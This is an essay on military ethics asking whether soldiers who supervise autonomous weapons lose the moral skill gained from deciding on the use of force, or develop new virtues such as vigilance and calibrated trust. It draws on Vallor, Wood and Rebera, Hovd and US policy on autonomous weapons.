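# Whether supervising autonomous weapons teaches soldiers new virtues or erodes the old ones

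## What military virtue is and what it means to supervise a weapon

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched them on. Many still have a soldier watching them. Suppose one guards the edge of a base. A soldier monitors it on a screen, where a box appears around each figure the software classes as a threat, and she can stop the weapon from firing. A box appears around a man walking towards the fence, and on the video his hands look empty. The software has been right all week, and the weapon will fire in a few seconds unless she stops it.

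A sentry with a rifle would have had to decide whether to shoot the man, but this soldier decides only whether to interfere. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that soldiers who no longer make the sentry's decision will lose the moral abilities it teaches. Others reply that supervising a machine requires its own virtues, including vigilance, well-judged trust and the courage to overrule a recommendation. The dispute depends on what a virtue is, how people acquire one, and what exactly the soldier at the screen has to do.

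### Virtue, practical wisdom and habituation

The idea of virtue in this debate comes largely from Aristotle. A virtue is a settled trait of character that disposes a person to act well, as honesty does in speech and courage in danger. People acquire virtues through what philosophers call habituation, which means repeatedly acting as the virtue requires, at first with guidance. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) uses honesty as an example. A learner begins by telling the truth with guidance from someone who is already honest. With practice, the learner comes to see why honesty is good and how to be honest well, including whom to tell, when, in what way and how much.

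That last ability is practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), which means seeing what matters morally in a situation and judging well what to do about it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe it as a virtue that governs the others. A person uses it to tell when bravery would become recklessness and to decide what to do when two virtues conflict. Wood and Rebera also hold that nobody can reduce it to rules, because if anyone could, engineers would probably have programmed it into the machines already. This argument is weaker than it looks, because machine-learning systems learn patterns that no one has written down as rules.

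For example, a young private at a road checkpoint may see a car coming towards him without slowing. His rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force, require him to signal, then to fire a warning shot, then to shoot if the car still threatens the post. But he has to judge for himself whether the driver is an attacker or a tired man who has missed the sign at dusk. In the first weeks a sergeant stands beside him, points out what to look for and goes over each stop with him afterwards. After dozens of cars, the private judges drivers' intentions sooner, and he shows both courage and restraint by waiting a second longer when waiting is right, at some risk to himself.

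Vallor quotes Aristotle's three conditions for calling such an act virtuous. The person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. A private who holds his fire only because he has frozen or fears a court martial does the right thing without virtue, as does one who would hold his fire on a quiet morning but not on the day after a friend's death. Vallor therefore separates virtue from moral skill, the practical know-how of moral judgment. A cynical sergeant might read every car correctly without caring who lives, while a private who cares a great deal but cannot read the cars will still shoot the wrong people. Because virtue needs this skill, anything that takes away the skill also endangers the virtue.

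An army that has rules still has reason to train character, partly because someone has to apply the rules. Vallor argues that neither sound rules of engagement nor a prior commitment to human values will prevent disaster if nobody in the chain of command can apply them with moral expertise. Rules also leave a good deal undecided. Wood and Rebera point out that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant whom soldiers can lawfully attack, but miss the facts that make it doubtful whether they should.

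Vallor's other reasons concern the soldier's place in society. She thinks ideals of soldierly character work as a kind of contract between those who fight and the community that sends them, though she does not think war itself is virtuous. These ideals encourage restraint towards civilians, and sometimes between enemies, and they help soldiers live with what they have done and come home. As evidence on homecoming, she contrasts American veterans of the Second World War, who returned to parades, with those of Vietnam, who returned to indifference or hostility. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two wars differed in many other ways, including how they ended.

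Wood and Rebera list the usual military virtues as courage (physical and moral), loyalty, honour, discipline, integrity and respect, and add restraint, compassion and mercy as virtues of growing prominence. Automation may affect these virtues differently. The soldier watching the fence from a bunker has little use for physical courage, but the man with empty hands needs her to show restraint.

### Flying, approving and monitoring

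Public argument about "human control" of weapons runs together three jobs that ask different things of the person who holds them.

A drone pilot flies an armed aircraft from a ground station that may be on another continent. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not aboard. The job is new mainly because of the distance. The crew still study the man at the fence, judge what he is doing, and release the weapon or hold it back.

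Someone who approves a machine's recommendations does less of this work. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. Nothing happens until a staff member looks at the video, sees no weapon, and stops the error from going further. Specialists say that such a person is *in the loop*, meaning that the machine waits for a human's approval.

In the corresponding American category, which the Department of Defense calls the semi-autonomous weapon system, the operator must select the particular target or group of targets. The group must be a specific one, such as a flight of enemy aircraft, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. The machine may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones selected and time the shot. The category also includes a homing missile fired at a tank that a soldier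 picked out unaided, so readers can't tell from the label alone how much judgment the human exercised.

The soldier in the opening example is *on the loop*, meaning that she monitors the weapon and it acts unless she stops it. Engineers call an arrangement supervisory control when a machine runs a task while a person sets goals, monitors and can intervene. Under the directive, her weapon is an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which gives operators the means to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Some autonomous weapons have no monitor, for instance because they operate beyond radio range, and the last human judgment is then the decision to launch them.

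Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does nothing: a weapon that needs approval does not fire, whereas a monitored weapon does. An approver's typical failing is to say yes too easily. An approver in doubt need only withhold consent, but a monitor in doubt must act quickly to stop a machine that is usually right.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not reliably show whether a supervisor approves each action or monitors the weapon. Vallor describes a supervisor of a cyber-defence system who approves or rejects each request to counterattack. She calls that person "on the loop", but in Wood and Rebera's usage the person is "in the loop". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds a wider disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Some weapons also have both modes, so a soldier can go from approving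 to monitoring when someone changes a setting.

Neither post guarantees real power over the weapon. Wood and Rebera note that the person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow, or may trust a computer's judgment over their own, a tendency called automation bias.

### Deskilling, reskilling and upskilling

Deskilling is the loss of skill in an occupation because its members no longer do the work that taught it. The worry about deskilling began in the factory, and its best-known statement is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Vallor cites the book for the case of machinists, whose skills lost their value when factories adopted automated machine tools. Machinists now load the part and watch the machine instead of judging each cut themselves.

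When computers took over filing and copying, many office workers moved to harder tasks that needed more knowledge, a change known as upskilling. Vallor says this is a large part of why scholars came to use the word "deskilling" less. In reskilling, a changed job replaces lost skills with different ones, which may be worth more or less than the old skills, or may be hard to compare with them.

Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill in a profession whose members no longer do the work that taught it. Moral reskilling replaces that skill with other moral skills that the new role teaches. If a computer estimates range and wind for a sniper, the sniper loses a technical skill but may still decide whether to shoot. If software chooses whom to shoot, the sniper loses practice in moral judgment, however much technical work remains. Moral upskilling is also possible. Vallor suggests that AI could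 show soldiers morally important features of a battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their decisions match the standards of their profession.

She also accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it. Reskilling needs the same scrutiny. A soldier at a screen may become expert at spotting software faults but lose the ability to recognise a frightened driver, and the new skill would not replace the old one.

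The US military is now deciding what some of these jobs will be. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that will bring its scattered drone efforts together, operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 gave the project's leaders until 4 December to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics. A career field shapes whom a service recruits, what it trains them to do and whom they learn from.

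### What the United States requires of the human

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Defense Department's January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that it placed no major new limits on developing such weapons.

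The directive's central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the rule does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 text lacks the guarantee in a 2012 magazine headline, quoted by Vallor, that a human would always decide when a robot kills. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without further human action, and requires three senior officials to approve them before formal development begins and three to approve them again before they enter service.

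Semi-autonomous weapons do not need such review. Neither do certain human-monitored weapons, chiefly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects when an attack is too fast or involves too many of them. The policy therefore most readily allows monitored weapons in situations where the monitor has the least time to think.

The directive places duties on people as well as on designs. Those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do and how to exercise judgment over it. The controls must show clearly what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. These duties come closest to addressing character where they call for care and judgment.

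Parts of the policy's 2023 wording may no longer apply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and as of late 2026 it is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the human-judgment standard into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. That would cover staff who never touch a weapon but work from software-generated target lists.

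US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### Demanding a virtue and teaching it

A rule that a human must exercise judgment does not give anyone that judgment. Similarly, a job can call for a virtue without instilling it. A night watchman needs to be alert, yet years of quiet nights may leave him less alert than when he started. Training can narrow the gap, depending on what it covers. The 2026 White House memorandum orders a curriculum on using AI systems in line with official guidance and on what those systems can and cannot do. A soldier could master this material and still misjudge the man at the fence.

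Those who predict moral deskilling must therefore show more than that supervisors make fewer decisions about force. They must also show that making those decisions taught soldiers to judge well, rather than just revealing which soldiers already could. Finally, they must show that supervision is not an adequate substitute and that soldiers cannot learn the same skill elsewhere in their careers. Shannon Vallor makes the fullest attempt, arguing that supervision cannot teach moral skill.

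It is fairly easy to show that someone supervising an autonomous weapon ought to be vigilant, to have calibrated trust (reliance on the machine that matches how reliable it is in the situation at hand), and to have the moral courage to stop it despite the risk of blame. Defenders of new virtues must also show that people who do the work develop these qualities over time, which is harder. The Patriot missile crews of 2003, whose supervision became passive, suggest that the work may instead weaken them. Even a unit full of excellent supervisors would not prove that the work taught them, because the service might have selected people who had learned judgment somewhere else, perhaps at a checkpoint, in a job that the next generation of supervisors will never have held.

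## Shannon Vallor's argument that supervision cannot teach moral skill

Vallor argues that military virtue requires moral skill, which soldiers acquire by repeatedly making moral decisions about force. Autonomous weapons take over those decisions. In her view, the power to veto a machine does not replace the lost practice, because a supervisor has too little time and too many machines to watch. Eventually, armies will have supervisors who have never made the decisions they are checking. Vallor presents this as a risk that armies can still avoid.

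Vallor grants the most hopeful forecasts of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, so that her argument doesn't depend on faulty machines. In these forecasts, weapons feel no anger, fear or desire for revenge and make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She thinks the world would still lose something, and compares this to the loss of handicraft. Many people would be sorry if nobody could make a chair by hand any more, even if factory chairs were just as good, and in her view moral skill matters far more than craft. But she accepts that fewer civilian deaths would have to count in the weapons' favour. Someone could therefore agree with all her premises and still deploy a weapon that saved enough lives.

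### How decisions about force teach

Vallor holds that reading about just war or the laws of war does not by itself make anyone act well. She also doubts that simulators have enough of war's richness and gravity to produce real virtue. In a 2015 paper quoted in *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023), she goes further and argues that soldiers can learn courage and discipline "only in the actual practical context of war", where success and failure have lifelong moral consequences.

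The 2013 version of Vallor's argument is easier to defend. A private who rehearses checkpoint stops with actors can learn to watch a car's speed and the driver's hands, but he does not find out how well he judges when he is frightened and might kill a family.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes one such decision, which he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, he heard from radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team that enemy fighters were close, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. After a panicked radio call, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

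Ramos had the authority to decide, learned quickly that he was wrong, and was still troubled by it seventeen years later. These are good conditions for learning, but his account does not show whether he judged better afterwards. He was already leading elite troops that day, so experience did not prevent the mistake.

Vallor argues that moral expertise includes the ability to see the right course quickly, without laborious calculation. This is her reply to the objection that soldiers in combat, like hurried supervisors, often decide in seconds. The private who has stopped dozens of cars can judge the next one quickly because of that experience, which a supervisor lacks if she has had only seconds for every decision since her first day.

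### Why a veto may not restore the practice

Vallor cites a Human Rights Watch report that several weapons already in use give the operator only a fraction of a second to stop them. In combat between uncrewed fighter aircraft, the satellite link's delay alone may be too long for a person to intervene.

Vallor also expects one person to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines. If a soldier supervised sixty machines and each proposed one attack an hour, the soldier would have a minute for each decision, or a second if each proposed one attack a minute. Vallor thinks such a supervisor might have less freedom to decide than an air traffic controller.

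Vallor also argues that an autonomous weapon cannot replace a sergeant as a model of virtue for a private, because its speed and its way of reaching decisions are too unlike a person's.

These objections depend on how an army arranges the work. Someone who approves attacks one at a time, with ten minutes of video and real authority to refuse, still has to weigh whether to kill. The crew of a ship's defensive gun has almost no time to decide, but shooting down an incoming missile seldom takes much moral judgment, so the crew loses little moral practice. Vallor's argument is strongest where software makes judgments about people that soldiers used to make and a human has only seconds to object, as at the fence.

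### The habit of deferring

A supervisor also forms habits. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that repeated deference shapes character as much as repeated independent judgment does. Both teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School and write about commanders and staffs who rely on software for advice. They think this reliance can erode practical wisdom even when the software makes decisions more accurate.

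If Ringquist and Thompson are right, each time the soldier at the fence lets the weapon proceed without thinking, she misses out on practice and strengthens the habit of not thinking. They also warn that an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence. They derive these claims from Aristotle and do not measure how officers' judgment changes.

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, takes the worry further by drawing on H. C. Kelman's 1973 account of massacres that authorities sanction. Kelman identified three processes that weaken restraint:

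- authorisation, in which an order seems to remove the need to judge;
- routinisation, in which killing becomes a series of mechanical steps;
- dehumanisation, in which victims lose their individual identity.

Güneysu expects operators to follow a successful machine as they would an experienced soldier, process its output as routine, and see the dead as numbers. On this view, supervisors would lose the will to object as well as their moral skill.

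Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling in Gaza, where Israeli forces used software to generate targets and some soldiers ridiculed dead and bereaved civilians. This is weak evidence about automation, because Güneysu also blames the imbalance between the two sides, the distance that technology creates and an older military culture, and does not separate their effects. In one example, soldiers filmed the demolition of buildings as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter, but the demolition need not have involved any machine's recommendation.

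Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects Vallor's conclusion. He argues that drone pilots are less likely to let pain, fear or anger distort their judgment, and that they gain experience in making decisions. He calls them "differently skilled, not de-skilled". But Biggar's pilots still choose whether to strike, so his example does not show that people who only monitor a weapon would develop the same skills.

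Güneysu instead answers that becoming "differently skilled" can include ending up with lesser skills. That is true, but Güneysu would have to show that the new skills are worth less, because Biggar denies that they are.

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, question whether deskilling is a suitable concept here. According to Güneysu, they also regard Vallor's expectation as speculative. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing. This evidence makes some loss of skill in armies more likely, but the lost skills need not be moral ones. For example, a nurse who relies on a monitor to track a patient's pulse may still see that the patient is frightened.

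### Whether a supervisor must have made the same decisions

In her example of the cyber-defence supervisor, Vallor assumes that the software chooses its counterattacks well, and she sets aside automation bias. She still asks how the supervisor could ever become competent to refuse a counterattack.

Vallor argues that someone fit to overrule a decision must have learned to make decisions "of the very same or a similar kind". This takes repeated practice, chances to learn from mistakes and successes, and correction from people who already have the expertise. Once software makes all such decisions, newcomers cannot get the practice, and eventually nobody is left to correct them.

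In the 2015 paper, as Hovd quotes it, Vallor goes further and says a supervisor must have more experience and practical wisdom than whoever she supervises. This requirement is too strong, because a supervisor can be useful just by noticing some things that the machine misses. A passenger who has never driven can shout that a child has run into the road, and the driver should brake. Similarly, the soldier at the fence might be worse than the software at classifying a thousand figures and still be right about the man with empty hands.

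The same passenger is little help when the driver must choose between braking on ice and steering off the road. Similarly, a person with no experience of targeting decisions might see that a weapon is about to fire on a child, but be unable to judge whether destroying an ammunition store is worth the likely harm to people in the clinic next door. Vallor's premise is plausible for close judgments but implausible for gross errors. If better software makes fewer gross errors, supervisors will be left mainly with the close cases, which inexperienced people handle worst.

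The premise also depends on which decisions count as similar, which Vallor does not specify. If only decisions about killing in war count, few soldiers in a peacetime army will ever qualify, but if an armed police officer's decisions also count, supervisors can learn in other jobs.

Vallor's 2013 paper also does not cover a supervisor who must judge each case before seeing the software's answer and who later learns the outcome. That supervisor would make decisions as well as review them, and so might learn some of the skill that Vallor says supervisors will lack.

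### Five conditions of practice

Vallor's two papers together suggest that a role teaches moral skill better when it involves frequent real decisions and when the person in it has the time and authority to make them, gets feedback on the results, has skilled people to learn from and feels the moral stakes. Most of these conditions come from the 2013 paper's accounts of expertise, hurried vetoes and simulators. The 2015 paper, in Hovd's summary, also stresses good models and enough opportunities to practise, and adds that learners themselves need basic motivation and certain emotional and cognitive resources.

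| Condition | Private at the checkpoint | Soldier watching the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent real decisions | Every car that fails to slow calls for one | She decides only when she doubts the machine |
| Time and authority | He has seconds, but he chooses whether to fire | She has seconds, and can only stop the weapon |
| Feedback | He usually finds out who was in the car | She may never find out who the man was |
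| Skilled people to learn from | A sergeant stands beside him | Her colleagues may never have stood guard themselves |
| Felt moral stakes | The driver is in front of him and he holds the rifle | The man is a figure on a screen and the machine fires |

Both soldiers have only seconds to decide, so they differ mainly in what they learn afterward. The private who holds his fire learns that he was right when the driver stops to ask for directions, but the soldier who stops her weapon from a screen may never know whether the man who wandered off was a farmer or a scout. An army could partly correct this by sending a patrol to find out and telling her the result. Vallor does not say how much of each condition a soldier needs, or whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another.

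### Hovd's reply and Hugh Thompson at My Lai

Hovd, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks Vallor's argument works only if military virtue has nothing in common with civilian virtue. He believes military courage is ordinary courage applied in war. On this view, a reasonably good person who joins an army can already recognise a great deal of right and wrong. She has to learn how war works but does not have to develop a new character.

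He rejects the idea of a special military virtue for two reasons. First, the idea would make civilian control of the armed forces hard to justify, because members of Congress have no more experience of combat decisions than the supervisors Vallor worries about. Second, the average soldier sees too little combat to form a habit from it, so soldiers who act well in war must draw on something they learned earlier.

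Hovd's main example is the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in two hamlets of the Vietnamese village of Son My, in the My Lai massacre. Thompson was supporting the operation from an observation helicopter. When he realised what was happening, he tried to stop it, at one point landing between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops.

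Hovd draws on Trent Angers's biography to trace this courage to Thompson's life before the army. Thompson's family valued discipline and integrity, and denounced racism in Georgia when he was growing up there. He had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal Church. Hovd thinks a man with this background could also supervise autonomous weapons well.

Thompson's biography alone cannot show how much his upbringing contributed to what he did. We would also need to know how many of the soldiers who took part in the killing had been Scouts and churchgoers. The case is also morally simple, because Thompson needed extraordinary courage to land his helicopter but not fine judgment to see that soldiers should not be killing unarmed villagers. He is good evidence that ordinary virtue can equip someone to stop a gross wrong, but weaker evidence that it can equip someone to judge an ambiguous case,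 such as a suspicious car at dusk.

The same is true of a story that Hovd takes from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre was with a sniper team in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six came towards them with some goats, acting as a lookout for the Taliban. According to Scharre, the laws of war made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, and nobody raised it as an option when they later discussed the failed mission. They did not need practice in similar cases to know that shooting her would have been wrong.

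Vallor can accept most of Hovd's criticism without giving up her argument. A new nurse's kindness is ordinary kindness, but she still has to learn how to tell a patient that he is dying. Hovd agrees that soldiers need new practical skills and an understanding of their situation, but he treats these as separate from the ability to tell right from wrong. Vallor, like Aristotle, thinks that seeing what matters in a situation is part of being good. Her view is more convincing in the checkpoint case, because a private who misreads the driver will do the wrong thing however decent he is. Hovd's criticism is stronger against the 2015 claim that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war.

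Hovd places the main danger of automation in institutions, and he uses basketball to explain it. The NBA widened the lane under the basket from 6 feet to 12 in 1951 and to 16 in 1964, which limited its tallest stars. Their abilities had not changed but were worth less under the new rules.

In the same way, a weapon that lets an army kill far more people without adding soldiers can change what it means to do a military job well, even if everyone's character stays the same. Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The government defended the strikes as limited and targeted, and a lawyer or operator who looked at one strike might agree. But civilians living under constantly circling drones suffered from the whole campaign, which no single operator could judge. Hovd therefore expects the more serious deskilling to occur among military leaders.

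*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that any gap in accountability results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices. It adds that leaders may use layers of computation to feel that violence is technically authorised and not their own. Institutions also decide how many machines each supervisor watches, how much time she has and whether anyone tells her what happened.

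Hovd's point mainly adds to Vallor's worry. Many senior officers began their careers in junior posts. If those posts stop teaching judgment, armies will later promote leaders who never learned it there.

### Whether practice in killing damages character

Vallor assumes that making decisions about force tends to improve soldiers if they do it well. But people form bad habits through practice just as they form good ones, and a soldier who kills often may become callous. Practice in using force can also include atrocities, as it did for the men who carried out the My Lai massacre.

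War can also cause moral injury, the lasting distress of people who have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022) treat moral injury as a form of character deterioration and ask whether armed forces therefore have a duty to let machines do the killing. They weigh moral injury against the opposite danger of moral deskilling, and conclude that automation would bring problematic trade-offs for military virtue.

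Moral injury may not always make a person's character worse. A soldier who cannot forgive himself for killing a child may be suffering because his conscience still works. The damage goes deeper if he gives up on being good. According to a summary on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, a 2019 book by Joseph Wiinikka-Lydon describes moral injury as the feeling that one can no longer strive to be good after what happened in war. Wiinikka-Lydon draws on the experiences of civilians in the Bosnian War, which suggests that moral injury is not limited to soldiers. A 2018 article by Tine Molendijk and colleagues, also listed on PhilArchive, finds the concept less clear than its popularity among clinicians suggests.

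Relieving soldiers of the need to fire may therefore protect them less than it seems to. The soldier at the fence does not fire, but if she lets the weapon kill an unarmed man, she has watched a death she could have prevented. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, examines this kind of moral entanglement between soldiers and their machines. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that autonomous weapons make killing systematic, which degrades the moral agency of the people who take part and encourages them to value their targets less.

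Practice in judging is also different from practice in killing. The private at the checkpoint may judge dozens of cars and never shoot anyone, and most of what he learns is when to hold his fire. The danger of moral injury gives armies a reason to reduce how often soldiers kill, but much less reason to reduce how often they decide carefully whether to kill. Automation could reduce the killing and preserve the practice in judging, for instance if an uncrewed vehicle at the checkpoint took the risk and gave the private more time to decide. But it exposes a soldier to killing without that practice when it leaves her to watch deaths she had no real chance to consider.

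### Which premises survive

Vallor is less pessimistic about supervision than her bleakest passages suggest. She accepts that deskilling is an empirical question and that some AI systems could improve moral skill. She also notes that armies can deskill soldiers without machines, by giving them legal templates and decision trees to follow in place of judgment. She thinks the best policy may be to automate only where human judgment fails consistently and gravely, and to give soldiers plenty of chances to practise elsewhere. She is more doubtful in her later paper, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*. In the past, automation eventually opened new areas in which people could develop expertise, but she warns that present technical, political and economic conditions may prevent that from happening again.

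The objections do not refute Vallor's premise that virtue needs moral skill, or a modest version of her claim that skill needs practice. Hovd gives good reason to think that soldiers can get some of this practice outside war, and the evidence on moral injury suggests that the quality of the practice matters as much as the amount.

The claim that automation removes practice in moral judgment is true of a soldier who has seconds to stop a weapon from shooting people, but much less true of a staff officer who has time to examine each target and refuse it. The premise about supervisors' expertise holds for close judgments, but a decent person with little experience can often recognise gross errors.

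Vallor makes a strong case that supervision will teach little moral skill when one person watches many machines, has no time to think and never learns whether their decisions were right. She has not shown that supervision can never teach it. She does not measure soldiers' judgment before and after automation, so it remains unclear how many supervisors will work in those conditions and how much judgment they will lose.

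## The virtues proposed for people who supervise autonomous systems

Wood and Rebera are more hopeful than Vallor. They argue that armed forces can responsibly use opaque systems, in which a user cannot see how an input leads to an output, if the people in charge have good character, sound judgment and some basic knowledge of the system. A system may be opaque in practice, perhaps because it has too many internal connections for anyone to check, or because engineers retrain it before anyone finishes reviewing the last version. It may also be opaque in principle, so that even its developers cannot fully explain it. Wood and Rebera think nearly all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways.

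One response is to build systems that explain their outputs. In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) propose that armed forces authorise systems for combat if the systems give clear, explainable reasons for their actions. Wood and Rebera accept that explanations can help, but say somebody still has to judge the explanations, and they focus on that person's character.

### Noticing what no rule covers

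Some facts matter in deciding whether to kill a person even though no set of rules covers them. Wood and Rebera's examples are "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier has a lawful target in his sights but hesitates because the man is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. They claim only that a targeting system could miss the reason for hesitating, without saying whether shooting the man would be wrong. Ramos describes a similar difficulty in city fighting, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

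Engineers could add examples of bathing men to the training data once somebody thought of them, so Wood and Rebera need the broader claim that war will keep producing relevant facts that nobody anticipated. That is plausible, but people miss relevant facts too. On the day Ramos's Rangers fired at the wrong place, all his sources agreed. He now thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

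Wood and Rebera also hold that people can learn to notice such facts. They learn feelings as well as behaviour, coming to enjoy acting well and to be ashamed of acting badly. People cannot process everything they see, so they rely on analogies and rules of thumb. Wood and Rebera count this apparent weakness as a strength, because it helps people see what very different situations have in common. People can also notice things they are not looking for. The soldier at the fence is looking for weapons, but she might notice that the man keeps calling out and peering under bushes, as people do when they have lost a dog.

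People can also apply the same ability to the machine. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who reads small cues about what the animal is doing and will probably do next. A dog handler can see that her dog has lost the scent without knowing how a dog's nose works. Similarly, the soldier at the fence might learn that her software becomes unreliable at dusk or mistakes garden tools for rifles. Wood and Rebera call this "getting to know" a system, much as one gets to know a new colleague.

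A handler may work for years with one dog whose habits change slowly, but engineers can replace a model overnight and leave the screen looking the same. Wood and Rebera note that some systems are retrained within weeks or months. A handler also sees when the dog has followed a false trail, whereas a soldier at a screen may never hear about the software's mistakes. Operators could come to know a weapon as a handler knows a dog only if the army kept each version in service long enough and told them where it had gone wrong.

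### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions deplete and that rest restores, so a nap is sometimes the right operational decision. Experience reduces the effort each decision takes, and a veteran may settle quickly and easily what a novice would have to work hard to decide.

Wood and Rebera illustrate the idea with a commander whose adversary is mobilising large air and ground forces, some of them uncrewed, but has not yet attacked. She can manage the situation now, but expects to lose control of it if the enemy opens another front, adds a new type of threat or begins sabotage behind her lines. More predictable software would not save her enough effort, and her superiors and subordinates are as overworked as she is. Wood and Rebera think she should consider an opaque system only in such circumstances, because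 their default is not to use one.

She has several ways to hand over part of the work:

- software could analyse surveillance data on every possible target;
- a system could launch interceptors when conditions that she has set in advance are met;
- an autonomous weapon could run the whole process of finding and attacking targets, but only against incoming missiles and drones.

These options would affect her moral judgment differently. She would lose little moral practice by handing over missile defence, and she would have more attention for decisions about people, which could improve her moral decisions. Surveillance software influences what she believes about every target, including people, even though it looks safer because it fires nothing. Wood and Rebera note that confirmation bias and the way software frames a choice matter a great deal for advisory systems but may have no effect on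 missile defence.

Wood and Rebera also use the idea to answer the worry about deskilling. If commanders delegate only when their judgment would otherwise run out, they will delegate less often and get more practice at using it. Wood and Rebera imagine a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 to 0. Anyone who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0. If they finish well above it, they delegated too much and should reflect on why.

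Suppose the commander starts the day at 100. Her present duties will take 60, including 30 for missile defence, and a second front would take another 60. Without help she would need 120, so she hands missile defence to a machine. If the second front opens, she uses 90 and finishes at 10, roughly as the test requires. If it never opens, she uses 30 and finishes at 70. By the test, she then delegated unnecessarily, although she made the same reasonable decision in both cases.

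The test also discourages her from keeping a reserve. A commander at 10 is poorly placed to deal with a surprise at midnight, and Wood and Rebera say elsewhere that she should know when to offload tasks to preserve her judgment. She also has to assess her own tiredness. They acknowledge that early lapses can go unnoticed, so her judgment may already be failing when she makes that assessment. She would do better to agree in advance on a sign that others can check, such as hours since she last slept.

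### Six supervisory virtues and their vices

Wood and Rebera name algorithmic literacy, intellectual humility and epistemic courage (courage in matters of belief) as virtues that work with AI may require. They also ask commanders for the honesty and courage to admit their own limits. Their comparison with an animal handler implies that calibrated trust is a virtue too. Anyone who monitors a weapon also needs vigilance and the willingness to override it, though Wood and Rebera list neither.

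Aristotle placed each virtue of character between two vices, one of too little and one of too much. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness. Wood and Rebera do not work out the vices of supervision, but a supervisor can have too little or too much of each of the six traits.

| Virtue | What it requires | Too little | Too much | An act that exercises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
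| Vigilant supervision | Looking for what the machine may have missed, even after a long run without errors | Complacency | Alarmism, which wears out attention on trifles | After a faultless week, a soldier still checks the man's hands |
| Calibrated trust | Relying on the machine as far as its record in these conditions justifies | Blanket suspicion | Credulity | An operator accepts its classifications at noon but checks each one at dusk |
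| Technical literacy | Knowing what the system can do and how it tends to fail | Ignorance of its limits | Absorption in the machine at the expense of the people it watches | An officer asks whether the training data included farmers carrying tools |
| Intellectual humility | Accepting that one's own reading may be wrong | Arrogance | Servility, or dropping a sound view whenever the machine disagrees | A soldier looks again at a man she had dismissed as harmless |
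| Courage to admit one's limits | Telling others that one can no longer judge well | Bravado | Defeatism, or giving up duties one could still perform | A commander tells her superior that she is too tired to approve strikes |
| Willingness to override | Stopping the machine for good reason despite the risk of blame | Timidity | Wilfulness, or overruling it to assert oneself | A soldier halts the weapon and defends her decision afterwards |

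Calibrated trust is harder to achieve than the table suggests. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) warns against treating reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. If software classifies 990 out of 1,000 human figures correctly, all ten errors might still involve farmers carrying tools on their shoulders. An operator who knew only the overall score would then trust the software too much when it classified such a farmer.

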